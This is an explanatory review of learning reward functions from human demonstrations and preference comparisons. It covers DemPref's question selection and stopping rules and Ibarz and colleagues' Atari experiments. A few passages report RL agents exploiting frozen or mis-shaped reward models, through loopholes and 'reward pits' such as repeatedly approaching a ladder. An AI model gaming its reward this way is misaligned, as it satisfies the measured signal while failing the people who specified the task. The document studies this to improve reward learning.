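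The experiment isolates the effect of the starting belief fairly well. No policy was learning at the same time, the program chose its questions by the same method in every condition, and Palan and colleagues did not use the version of DemPref that includes the demonstration among the options in each question. However, the method picks questions using the current belief, so a better belief also leads to better questions. The saving therefore comes from both the demonstration itself and the more useful questions that followed.

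The demonstrations, though, came from an optimisation program that knew the true weights and searched for a trajectory with high reward. The experiment therefore shows how many questions such a demonstration can replace, but a person with a joystick may provide a much worse one. The researchers also chose just one set of true weights for each task, so the eight runs don't show how the saving varies between people who want different things.

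### Why three demonstrations could be worse than one

More demonstrations didn't always help. Three were better than one on Lunar Lander, but on Driver they were better only during the first 10 questions. On Fetch, three demonstrations were worse than one, though still better than none.

Palan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations. Good ones are harder to produce on Fetch than on the other tasks, and several poor ones concentrate the belief further from the true weights. This slows the program down because the formula adds up the features of all the demonstrations, so three with the same features have the same effect as one with β three times as large.

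Suppose the true weights in the four-candidate example are (0, 1), but every demonstration has features (3, 1). After one demonstration, the program assigns (1, 0) about 7 times the probability of the true weights, and after three demonstrations, about 400 times. If each answer to a comparison then doubles the odds in favour of the true weights, it takes three answers to make them more likely than (1, 0) after one demonstration, and nine answers after three demonstrations.

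A computer produced these demonstrations, so if they were poor, the cause was the optimisation program's difficulty with the arm's movements rather than anyone's trouble with a joystick. The missing denominator could also have contributed. When the robot can produce only (3, 1) and (3, −1), a person with weights (0, 1) who demonstrates (3, 1) has given the best possible demonstration, but DemPref's formula still moves the belief towards (1, 0), and three perfect demonstrations would move it further. The simulations don't separate these two causes.

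Palan and colleagues found that a single demonstration led to reliable improvements on all three tasks, and they used one in their other experiments. Bıyık and colleagues leave open how many demonstrations are best and how a program could recognise the helpful ones.

### Fifteen people and a real arm

The user study compared DemPref with learning from demonstrations alone, rather than from comparisons alone as in the simulations. Fifteen people, six of whom had experience in robotics, trained a physical Fetch arm on the same reaching task. They steered the arm from a keyboard after some practice.

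Each person trained the arm with two methods, and the researchers varied which came first. One method was Bayesian IRL, which infers a belief about the reward from demonstrations, and here it used five. The other was DemPref, which used one demonstration and 15 comparisons. DemPref's first stage is itself a form of Bayesian IRL, so the study in effect tested whether the robot learns more from four extra demonstrations or from 15 comparisons. The researchers had chosen these numbers so that both methods came about equally close to the true reward with a simulated person.

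A reinforcement learning algorithm then trained a policy in simulation on each learned reward. The participants watched the real arm carry out three trajectories from each policy, in a different scene from the one they had used for training. When asked which robot did the task better, they significantly favoured DemPref (p = 0.02, so a difference this large would be unlikely if they had no preference overall). They also preferred to use DemPref for a similar task (p = 0.02).

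The two methods had been about equal with a simulated person, so the difference fits the argument that real people judge trajectories better than they demonstrate them. Several participants complained about the controls. A Stanford AI Lab blog post about the work describes a demonstration in which the arm moved in jerks and didn't fully reach the goal, even though the person controlling it had extensive experience with robots.

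Many of the robots trained by IRL did much worse than the researchers expected, and often didn't even reach for the goal. In several cases the learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the box. In one of the two test scenes the box was closer to the robot than in training, so the robot would have lost more reward by moving towards the goal than it would have gained by reaching it.

The paper calls this overfitting to the training scene and suggests that better features and more varied scenes would help. The Stanford AI Lab attributes it to poor demonstrations. Both explanations are plausible, and both causes could contribute. A demonstration that stays away from the box and stops short of the goal seems to show that the person cares mostly about avoiding the box, and a single training scene provides little evidence to correct that inference.

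The participants didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), despite their trouble with the controls. Several disliked waiting about 45 seconds for the program to generate each question, and one pointed out that IRL had taken less time overall.

No one in this study trained the arm with comparisons alone, which the Stanford AI Lab says would usually be too slow to be practical on such a robot. The study therefore supports adding comparisons to demonstrations, but the evidence that a demonstration reduces the number of comparisons needed comes only from the simulations, where people provided neither the demonstrations nor the answers.

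### What the features leave out

These results all also depend on someone having chosen suitable features. DemPref can learn how much a person cares about each feature, but nothing about what the features don't measure. The Stanford AI Lab describes the arm's task as moving smoothly to the goal, yet none of the three Fetch features measures smoothness. A smooth movement and a jerky one with the same average distances and height get the same score whatever the weights, so no demonstrations or comparisons could teach the robot that a person wants smooth movement.

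Because the reward is linear, each extra centimetre from the box changes it by the same amount at any distance. A person probably cares a lot about the difference between 1 and 2 centimetres and very little about the difference between 50 and 51. A designer can capture this with another feature, such as the share of time the gripper spends within 5 centimetres of the box, but has to know in advance that the feature matters. Bıyık and colleagues list the linear reward as a limitation. They had already developed a way to learn nonlinear rewards from comparisons, but thought adding demonstrations to it might be difficult.

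The first stage also takes little computation because the reward is simple. With only three or four unknown weights, a program can track a probability distribution over all their possible values and update it after every answer. A neural network that scores the screen of a video game has far too many weights for this, and no list of features to start from.

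## Choosing the questions that follow the demonstrations

After DemPref forms a belief from the demonstrations, it chooses which trajectories to show the person next. Ideally it would plan a whole sequence of questions, each depending on the answers so far, but finding the best sequence is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for large problems. Bıyık and colleagues therefore use a greedy method. The program scores each possible question by the expected benefit of the next answer alone, asks the question with the highest score, updates its belief and repeats. For most of their experiments, they generated 500,000 random pairs of trajectories in advance, and the program searched this list for every question.

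### Volume removal

The DemPref simulations and user study described above scored questions by volume removal. When the person answers, the program updates its belief with Bayes' rule as before. Until it rescales the new probabilities, they add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume that the answer removed. If the program expected answer $q$ with probability $P(q)$, the answer removes $1 - P(q)$. On average, a question $Q$ therefore removes

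$$V(Q) = \sum_{q} P(q)\,\big(1 - P(q)\big) = 1 - \sum_{q} P(q)^2.$$

With $K$ options, this is at most $1 - 1/K$, or one half for two options. It reaches that maximum when the program assigns every answer the same probability.

So volume removal favours questions whose answers the program can't predict. But an answer can also be unpredictable because the question is useless. If the program shows the same trajectory twice, the person can only pick at random. The program predicts each answer with probability one half, so the question gets the highest possible score, although the answer can't change the belief. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options is always a global optimum of volume removal. The version in the original DemPref paper maximises the smaller of the volumes that the two answers would remove, and it has the same flaw.

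In practice, programs that use volume removal still learn. The search has many local optima, and the program usually settles on one of those instead of an identical pair. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) concludes that volume removal works because the global optimum is hard to find. A more thorough search could therefore make the questions worse.

### Information gain

Their alternative is to choose the question whose answer carries the most information about the weights $\omega$:

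$$I(\omega; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\big].$$

This is the same mutual information as before. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the person's uncertainty, averaged over the belief. A question scores well if the program can't guess the answer but the person can give it confidently.

In the four-candidate example, the program gave probability 0.50 to weights (1, 0) and 0.42 to (0.71, 0.71) after the demonstration. Without the two unlikely candidates, these rescale to 0.54 and 0.46. Suppose the next question is the same comparison as before, between trajectories with features (2, 0) and (1, 2). People with these weights would pick the first trajectory 73% and 33% of the time, respectively, so the predicted probability of that answer is 0.54 × 0.73 + 0.46 × 0.33 = 0.55, which is an uncertainty of 0.99 bits.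 But even if the program knew the person's weights, the uncertainty would still be 0.84 or 0.92 bits, or 0.87 on average. The answer would therefore provide only 0.12 bits of information about the weights.

The choice is easier when the trajectories differ by three times as much, with features (6, 0) and (3, 6). The two people would now pick the first trajectory 95% and 11% of the time, respectively.

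| Options | Volume removed | Program's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same trajectory twice | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (2, 0) and (1, 2) | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| (6, 0) and (3, 6) | 0.491 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

Volume removal ranks these three questions in exactly the wrong order. The differences in volume are tiny, but a program that always picks the question that removes the most volume will still choose based on them.

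With real features, the program estimates both terms by averaging over weight vectors sampled from the belief. This produces better questions than volume removal with about the same amount of computation.

### Whether people find the questions easier

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two scores with simulated people, using 100 random true rewards on each of four tasks. With information gain, the program learned faster on all four tasks, and the simulated people gave fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions.

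Half of these simulations added an "About Equal" button. In the response model, a person presses it 46% of the time when the two rewards are the same and 10% of the time when they differ by 3. The button helped volume removal in particular, because a pair of identical trajectories is no longer an optimal question, but information gain still did better.

Real people then answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. Fifteen people did this for two simulated tasks, Driver and Tosser (a robot that throws a capsule into baskets), and 12 did it for the physical Fetch arm. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). With these questions, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, but this difference was significant only for Driver and Tosser. At the end,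 participants in these two tasks watched the best trajectory under each learned reward and significantly preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

These comparisons started from a uniform belief, with no demonstrations. The earlier user study of DemPref included demonstrations but used volume removal, so neither study tested the full method on people. Bıyık and colleagues also cite later research in which easy questions could mislead people into thinking that the robot hadn't learned something it had.

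### Should the demonstrations come first?

DemPref collects demonstrations before asking preference questions. Bıyık and colleagues present a theorem that this order provides at least as much information as the reverse. They argue that a person would give the same demonstration at any time, because it doesn't depend on the program's current estimate of the reward function. The program uses that estimate to choose its questions, so it can choose better ones if it already has the demonstration.

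To make this precise, let $\mathcal{D}$ be the demonstrations, $q^*$ the answers to questions chosen after them, and $\tilde q$ the answers to questions chosen before them. Whatever the order, the total information is that of the demonstrations plus whatever the answers add to it. The theorem therefore depends on one inequality:

$$I(\omega; \mathcal{D}) + I(\omega; q^* \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\ge\; I(\omega; \mathcal{D}) + I(\omega; \tilde q \mid \mathcal{D}).$$

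For a single question this is true by definition, since the program picked the question that maximises the left-hand side. (It does need the correct belief to do so. DemPref leaves out the denominator in the probability of a demonstration, so the best question under its belief may not be the best one under the correct belief.)

For several questions, the inequality doesn't follow. A greedy program maximises the information from each next answer, which need not maximise the total. Suppose that eight rewards remain equally likely after the demonstration, and the program can ask two of these three questions:

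| Question | Rewards for which "left" is right | Rewards for which "right" is right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| B | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 7, 8 |

The person never makes a mistake on C but answers A and B wrongly 1% of the time. C therefore provides 1 bit and the others 0.92 bits each, so a greedy program asks C first. Four rewards remain, and either A or B would split them three to one, so the second answer adds only 0.74 bits. The total is 1.74 bits, while A and B together would have provided 1.84.

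A program that asked its questions before the demonstration might have chosen A and B. Suppose there were originally eight more rewards, which match the first eight on A and B, but the answer to C is "left" for all of them. Before the demonstration, C would have been worth only 0.81 bits. If the demonstration reveals only which group of eight contains the true reward, asking the questions first loses 0.05 bits on average.

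This doesn't refute the theorem for robots, because a program that can pick from 500,000 pairs is much less restricted. But the published proof covers only one question. *Asking Easy Questions* claimed that greedily choosing questions by information gain comes close to the best possible sequence. The later journal article withdraws this guarantee but doesn't connect the withdrawal to the ordering theorem. Even a near-optimal sequence wouldn't be enough to establish the inequality.

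Their simulations weakly support giving the demonstration before the questions. On the same four tasks, with 100 random true rewards, they compared three programs that each asked up to 15 questions. One started with a single demonstration, one added it after the questions, and one never used it. The program without a demonstration did clearly worse, especially after few questions. Starting with the demonstration was consistently more accurate than adding it later, but only slightly. They used only one demonstration because more would have made this difference very small. So most of the benefit comes from having a demonstration at all, whether it is given before or after the questions.

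The experiment by Jeon and colleagues described above, in which the program chose the type of feedback itself, also supports starting with demonstrations. The program reached lower regret (the reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one) than with demonstrations alone, and needed fewer turns than with comparisons alone. Jeon and colleagues regard this as support for the order that Palan and colleagues fixed by hand.

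The selection rule gave demonstrations a slight advantage, however. The program scored a demonstration by the average number of candidate rewards it would leave, but a comparison by the worst-case number. It also counted each as one turn, although a demonstration usually takes much longer. Jeon and colleagues point out that a program could subtract a penalty for human time from the expected information of each type. Their experiment didn't do this, so it doesn't show which order saves the most time.

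### Demonstrations that lead to the wrong questions

Starting with a demonstration can also make the early questions worse. For example, someone might teach a robot to carry a mug of coffee by keeping it well away from a laptop, but pay no attention to how close it gets to a person. The resulting belief about how much the distance to the person matters may be wrong but have little uncertainty. Selecting questions by information gain favors those that reduce uncertainty, so the early questions are unlikely to be about that distance.

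Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, correct the belief before the first question. They sort the features into three groups. A statistical test on the variance in the demonstrations identifies features that the person neglected, and a language model identifies irrelevant features from the task description. The program keeps what it learned about the remaining features. It resets its belief about the neglected features' weights so that all values are again equally plausible, and pushes the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. Most of the uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, so the unchanged information-gain formula selects questions about them.

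The robot also tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to focus on those. The program then interprets the answer as if the person had ignored everything else. This makes the answer more informative if they comply, but misleading if they chose based on another feature.

In simulations of a robot arm with seven joints, the corrected belief outperformed the usual one by up to 30.8% when the program could ask only a few questions. The simulated demonstrators neglected some features completely, which suits a method designed to detect neglect. In a user study, the corrected belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. The user study is better evidence than the DemPref studies that information gain works with real people after demonstrations, but it also suggests that the belief needs to be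 corrected first.

Other recent work improves the choice of questions without starting from demonstrations. *CRED* (2026) uses information gain to choose the environment as well as the trajectories, because some environments reveal more about a person's priorities than others. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares active selection with random selection on 12 tasks from D4RL, a public collection of recorded robot data.

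### Keeping the demonstration among the options

In iterated correction, the version of DemPref mentioned earlier, Palan and colleagues ask the person to rank the demonstration against two new trajectories, and the winner takes the demonstration's place in the next question. If there are several demonstrations, the program picks one at random for each question and replaces it with the winner. Iterated correction guards against searches that stop at a poor local optimum and produce only bad trajectories.

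The test of iterated correction used the best and the worst of 100 generated demonstrations. The table gives the number of questions DemPref needed without iterated correction to match the accuracy it reached after 10 questions with iterated correction.

| Task | Worst demonstration | Best demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Well over 25 | About 20 |
| Lunar Lander | About 20 | About 15 |

The improvement was larger with the poor demonstration on both tasks, and it was not statistically significant for the good demonstration on Lunar Lander. Palan and colleagues attribute this to volume removal's tendency to produce trajectories that are very different from each other. A trajectory better than an excellent demonstration will probably resemble that demonstration, so the program is unlikely to propose it, while a poor demonstration is easier to improve on.

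Some of the gain may be unrelated to the demonstration. In standard DemPref, the person chooses between two trajectories, while in iterated correction they rank three, which can provide more information.

A separate simulation on the same two tasks measured the value of ranking without demonstrations. The program showed three or five trajectories and asked for either the favourite or a full ranking. Full rankings led to faster learning with both three and five trajectories, and ranking three worked as well as picking the best of five. This is plausible because a ranking of three can provide up to 2.6 bits of information, while a choice from five can provide at most 2.3.

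A person ranking three trajectories watches two fewer, but must also rank the two that remain after choosing a favorite. The simulations counted only questions, so they can't show how much time this saves. Fewer questions would at least mean fewer of the 45-second waits from the user study.

### When to stop asking

Each answer tends to leave less to learn, and at some point another question isn't worth the person's time. Bıyık and colleagues give every question a cost $c(Q)$ and stop as soon as

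$$\max_Q \big[\, I(\omega; q \mid Q) - c(Q) \,\big] < 0,$$

that is, when even the best question costs more than it is expected to teach. If every question in the example with two weight vectors cost 0.2 bits, the program would ask about (6, 0) and (3, 6), which provides 0.61 bits, but wouldn't bother with (2, 0) and (1, 2).

The cost has to be in bits, so somebody must decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth. The researchers adjusted the cost on 100 simulated people so that the program would stop roughly when its accuracy levelled off. With 100 new simulated people, it stopped near the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

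They also claim to prove that this rule is optimal. Their proof relies on the claim that no later question can be worth more than the best one available now, because information already gained only reduces what another answer can add. That is true on average for a list of questions fixed in advance. But DemPref chooses each question after seeing the previous answer, and a surprising answer can make the next question much more valuable.

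Suppose the demonstrations leave the program 95% sure of one reward, with the other 5% spread evenly over 16 alternatives. The person never makes mistakes, and the program deducts 0.3 bits from the value of each question. The best question is whether the favoured reward is right, but it provides only 0.29 bits on average, so the program stops. If it asked anyway, there would be a 5% chance that the answer was no, and four more questions would then identify the true reward, each providing a full bit. Averaged over both answers, continuing would gain 0.13 bits after the deductions. A program that gives too much weight to its demonstrations can therefore stop before asking the question that would have revealed the mistake.

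## Demonstrations and preferences together in Atari games

DemPref's way of using demonstrations doesn't work for a reward model with as many weights as a neural network. In 2018, a year before DemPref, Ibarz and colleagues ran the first large test of demonstrations and preferences with neural networks, on nine Atari games. They used the demonstrations mainly to train the policy, and in some experiments also to train the reward model.

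### The protocol

Most of the steps prepare the agent, and the last one repeats until training ends:

1. An expert plays the game. Here the expert was a game tester, who played each game between three and nine times.
2. The policy trains on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
3. The cloned policy plays the game. The program takes clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds each, from random points in its trajectories and puts them in pairs.
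4. An annotator compares up to 500 of these pairs. In some experiments, the program adds automatic labels.
5. The program fits the reward model to all the labels.
6. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
7. The policy plays 100,000 steps and trains on the reward model's scores. The annotator then compares clips from these steps, and the program updates the reward model.

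Step 7 repeats 500 times, for a total of 50 million game steps, or about 39 days of continuous play. The annotator does the most work early on. With the largest number of labels, the annotator makes roughly 50 comparisons per round at first and about 5 per round at the end.

The loop is close to the one from Christiano and colleagues, but uses one reward model instead of three. Ibarz and colleagues tried choosing clips by how much several models disagreed, which was no better than choosing at random and slowed the updates. Keeping the annotator in the loop mattered, because agents trained on a frozen reward model found loopholes in it in three games.

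### Why the policy trains on the demonstrations twice

The policy in these experiments is a Q-network. It looks at the screen and estimates, for each of the 18 possible actions, how much reward the agent will collect from then on if it takes that action. The agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate, or Q-value. Q-learning improves the estimates by making them consistent from one step to the next:

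$$Q(s, a) \approx r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, set to 0.99. The value of an action should equal its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

To learn from demonstrations as well, the agent uses an algorithm called DQfD, which Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, had designed for games with a known score. It adds a second loss that favours the expert's action $a_E$:

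$$J_E = \max_{a} \big[ Q(s, a) + \ell(a_E, a) \big] - Q(s, a_E).$$

The margin $\ell$ is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for every other action. Suppose the expert jumped, and the network gives jumping a value of 3, moving left 2.5 and every other action less than 2. Adding the margin raises moving left to 3.5, which is 0.5 above jumping, so the loss is 0.5. Although jumping already has the highest value, training keeps adjusting the network until jumping leads every other action by at least 1.

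Hester and colleagues explain why the agent needs both losses. The expert takes only one action in each state, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about the other actions, and the network's values for those are arbitrary. Q-learning alone would pass the highest of these values back to earlier states. With only the margin loss, the agent copies the expert, but its Q-values don't predict future reward, so they are not a sound starting point for reinforcement learning. Removing either the margin loss or part of the Q-learning loss made the agent do worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert.

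Q-learning requires a reward for every step, but a demonstration contains only screens and actions. In games with a known score, the score serves as the reward. Here the rewards have to come from the reward model, which can't learn anything until an annotator has compared some clips, and no clips are worth comparing until the policy can play a little. The first round of training on demonstrations gets the policy to that level by teaching it to imitate them. It learns little else in this round, because the reward model still gives small random scores and the Q-learning loss is just noise. Ibarz and colleagues say this noise acts as a mild regulariser (something that discourages overfitting). Once the reward model has learned from the first comparisons, the second round can teach the policy how valuable the situations in the demonstrations are.

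### Demonstrations that stay in the buffer

The agent stores its last million steps in a replay buffer and trains on small batches drawn from it. The demonstrations stay in the buffer permanently, with a bonus that makes the agent draw them more often. The buffer contains no rewards. The reward model scores each batch when the agent draws it, so even old steps get up-to-date scores.

The margin loss also applies to the demonstrations throughout training, and its effect is strong. The program rescales the reward model's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 per step, so a lead of 1 equals the total reward from more than 20 consecutive steps at one standard deviation above the average.

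Two of the three reviewers for NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, questioned this design. One pointed out that poor demonstrations will keep pulling the policy in the wrong direction even when the preferences could improve it. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the margin loss during training. The agent improved in Enduro, where the demonstrations were weak, but got worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye as the loss faded.

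This fits an observation by Hester and colleagues. Their agent samples a step more often when its Q-value estimate for that step has a larger error, and in the hardest games it sampled steps from the demonstrations increasingly often during training. They suggest that this is because when the agent reaches new screens, it can make new use of the parts of the demonstrations that show those screens.

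The dependence on demonstrations also makes the agent fragile. Ibarz and colleagues blanked out the score on the screen so that neither network could use it. They once accidentally blanked a slightly different area in the demonstrations than in the agent's own play. This mismatch reduced the agent's score to zero in the games where it relied most on demonstrations.

### Automatic labels

So far, the demonstrations have trained only the policy, but one of the setups also uses them to generate automatic labels for the reward model. Each comparison in the first batch contains two clips of the cloned policy. The program pairs each of these with a random clip from the demonstrations, and the demonstration clip is always labeled as preferred. A request for $k$ labels therefore yields $2k$ additional automatic ones.

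The reward model starts with 1,500 labels, 500 requested ones and 1,000 automatic ones. The program generates no more automatic labels after that, so they make up about 13% of the total by the end of the longest schedule.

The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes the assumption behind these labels as being that human trajectories are always preferable to the agent's. This can't be quite true for single clips, because in 1.7 seconds an expert may do nothing of note or even lose a life, while the clone happens to score.

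In games where points are rare, the automatic labels are often false, but these errors may help. Most pairs of clips from Montezuma's Revenge have equal scores, yet the label still favours the expert. This probably teaches the reward model to give higher rewards to the rooms and positions that the expert passes through on the way to the next points, which gives the agent the guidance it needs to explore. Ibarz and colleagues note the resemblance to generative adversarial imitation learning, a form of IRL in which a classifier learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward when the classifier mistakes its behaviour for the expert's.

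The labels are more harmful when the expert lacks a skill that the task rewards, because the reward model then learns to favour play without that skill. They would also become false once the agent played better than the expert. The protocol avoids this second problem by using only clips of the initial clone, which usually plays much worse than the person it copied.

The setups with and without automatic labels start from the same kind of clone and choose clips in the same way, so comparing them shows fairly directly what the reward model gains from demonstrations, separately from what the policy gains.

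### Nine games and four label schedules

Ibarz and colleagues took six games from earlier work by Christiano and colleagues: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert and Seaquest. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because an agent can hardly make progress in these without help.

The Atari experiments compared four setups: imitation alone, preferences alone, both together, and both together with automatic labels added. Every setup except imitation ran with four label schedules. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, and the others had a half, a quarter and a sixth (1,133) as many. Each condition was run three times and scored after 50 million steps.

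In most runs, a synthetic annotator compared the clips by their points. The agent received no signal when it lost a life or the game ended, so in every game except Pong the synthetic annotator counted the end of a game as a penalty.

The table gives average scores. The two preference columns use the full schedule. The imitation and true-reward scores come from Hester and colleagues, who used the same demonstrations but trained with reinforcement learning for up to 200 million steps and reported scores from the best stretch. Those scores are therefore only roughly comparable with the preference scores.

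| Game | Expert | Imitation alone | Preferences alone | Both, with automatic labels | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 4 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
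| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

(For Hero, Ibarz and colleagues give the score with preferences alone only in a graph.)

### Games that need a guide

Demonstrations helped most in Q\*bert and the three games chosen for their difficulty. Without demonstrations, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and extra labels made no difference in Hero. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and the smallest schedule of labels did better than one without demonstrations but with the full schedule, which had six times as many labels.

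These gains also appear without automatic labels. In that setup, the reward model is never trained on demonstrations, so the gains must come from the policy and from the better clips that a better policy produces for the annotator. Automatic labels raised the scores further in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but made no significant difference in most of the other games.

Using only 20% of the demonstrations, typically a single game, already improved performance significantly, and using half worked about as well as using all of them. Recording more demonstrations therefore probably wouldn't help much. This partly answers another NeurIPS reviewer, who wondered whether people should spend their time on more demonstrations instead of comparisons. But nobody ran the experiment the reviewer asked for, with the same number of hours spent on either kind of feedback.

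Even with both kinds of feedback, the agent scored far below the expert in these four games. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached about a tenth of the expert's score. Learning from comparisons explains only part of this gap, since an agent trained with the same demonstrations and the true score did only somewhat better.

### Games where demonstrations did little or did harm

As in Pong, demonstrations made no significant difference in Beamrider and Breakout, where the agent can also find rewarding behaviour by itself.

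Demonstrations didn't help in Seaquest, even though they were excellent. The player controls a submarine that must surface for air and to deliver the divers it has picked up. The expert averaged over 74,000 points, while the agent trained with both kinds of feedback and automatic labels scored 500 and never learned to resurface. Ibarz and colleagues trace this to the reward. The penalty for ending the game was small, and the extra time to shoot enemies while staying under water made up for it. The comparisons also didn't convey how much more divers are worth than enemies.

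In Enduro, a driving game, demonstrations lowered the agent's score. The agent reached 1,600 points from preferences alone but only 1,200 with demonstrations and automatic labels. The expert averaged 641. More labels improved the score only when there were no demonstrations. Phasing out the margin loss helped, which suggests that demonstrations did harm because the agent was pushed to keep copying a mediocre driver.

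Breakout shows that automatic labels can do harm even when imitation doesn't. The labels favoured an expert who never dug the tunnel through the wall, and the agent's score fell. The size of the drop is uncertain because each average covers only three runs, and scores vary a lot depending on whether the agent discovers the tunnel.

In Private Eye, by contrast, the preferences hurt performance. The cloned policy is already good, and Hester and colleagues' agent averaged 43,048 points from imitation alone and 42,457 when it also used reinforcement learning on the true score. When Ibarz and colleagues added preferences without automatic labels, the agent became much worse than the clone. They don't isolate the cause, but comparisons carry little information in this game, because most pairs are ties and the rest can't show that some events are worth 10 points and others 25,000. A policy trained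 to maximize reward from a model fitted to such labels may unlearn what it had copied. With automatic labels, the score rose to 52,000.

### How often the combination beat imitation

The paper gives three counts of how often combining demonstrations and preferences beat imitation. Without automatic labels, the combination won in 8 of 9 games, all except Private Eye. With only about 1,000 comparisons, it won in 7 of 9, a number the abstract repeats without mentioning how few comparisons were used. In 6 of 9 games, it won in every condition, including the smallest schedule.

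Imitation is a weak baseline, though. In Pong, where losing every point gives a score of −21, the imitating agent of Hester and colleagues averaged about −20. In Q\*bert it earned about 6% of the demonstrator's score. They found that imitation fell short of the demonstrator in every game and often couldn't predict the demonstrator's actions even on the screens it had trained on, which may be because people react to things the network can't see, such as what happened several seconds ago. Beating imitation therefore shows that comparisons help, but not that the agent plays well.

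Beating the expert is a harder test. Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman performance in Pong and Enduro, but their human baseline was a single game tester, who was losing at Pong. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) counts a third game, Breakout, because the average score of 85 is slightly higher than the expert's best score of 79.

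### Human annotators against the synthetic one

Both of these counts rest mostly on synthetic annotators, which was another NeurIPS reviewer's largest concern. An annotator that uses the score might just be giving the agent the game's reward indirectly, in which case the fair comparison would be with an agent trained on the score itself. The last column of the table gives that comparison, and the agent trained on the true reward did better in seven of the nine games. Ibarz and colleagues reply that this is unfair because their 6,800 comparisons cover at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of their agent's experience, while the other agent received a reward at every step.

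Human annotators also provided preferences for the combination without automatic labels, on the full schedule and on half of it. They were contractors with no experience in reinforcement learning, and each condition had only one run. Results with human annotators were better than with the synthetic annotator in Beamrider, about as good in most other games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

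To find out why, the researchers plotted the learned reward against the true one over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the two agreed perfectly, the points would lie on a straight line. In Q\*bert, the reward model trained by people didn't distinguish between covering one tile and covering two in a short clip, but its reward matched the score well over 1,000 steps, so the agent still learned. In the three games where people did worse, the learned reward didn't follow the true one.

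One reason is that the annotators tried to shape the reward by rewarding steps towards the goal as well as the goal itself. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked clips down when the character died, although the game's score doesn't punish death. The agent learned to be passive, because doing nothing made it die less often. The annotators also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeats the same fruitless behaviour. If the reward model rewards approaching a ladder, the agent can collect that reward repeatedly by stepping back and approaching again.

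The instructions may have contributed. The contractors were told to judge only what they could see in the clip, as in the study by Christiano and colleagues. That study's guide for annotators describes a clip showing a death as "definitely bad". For Breakout, it lists hitting the ball, which the contractors rewarded too much, first, ahead of breaking the blocks. If the contractors worked from this guide, they were following instructions in some of what looks like their own shaping.

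Shaping can also help. In the earlier study, human annotators gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars in Enduro, and the agent did better than one trained on the true score. Ibarz and colleagues suspect that something similar explains their result in Beamrider. They conclude that demonstrations are a more consistent way for people to guide exploration.

The other reason is that 5 to 10% of people's labels were wrong. The researchers tested the effect by having the synthetic annotator make mistakes at various rates. At the human rate, performance hardly dropped in most games, but it dropped sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, which would explain the drop. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pairs differ in score and the rest are ties. An annotator who gets 5% of each kind wrong, and picks a winner in the mislabeled ties, produces 19 correct preferences and 49 false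 ones from the ties.

The timing of the labels also differed, though the paper doesn't count this among the causes. The synthetic annotator labelled new clips after every round of 100,000 steps. People labelled them about every six hours, or every 12 rounds, so their agents had longer to exploit an outdated reward model before anyone could correct it.

### After 2018

The experiments showed that a neural network can learn from demonstrations and comparisons together, and that demonstrations help most where exploration is difficult. The experiments did little to prepare the reward model before people gave their first answers, and the few attempts to pretrain it on other image data brought only slight gains.

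Later work tested some parts of the method separately. In 2021, a team in a competition to train agents in Minecraft, an open-ended building game, combined DQfD with a reward model that learned from comparisons between demonstrations and the agent's behaviour. *DIP-RL* (Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues, 2023) reports that the learned reward didn't significantly improve that team's agent. This is some evidence that the demonstrations in the buffer can account for most of an agent's performance.

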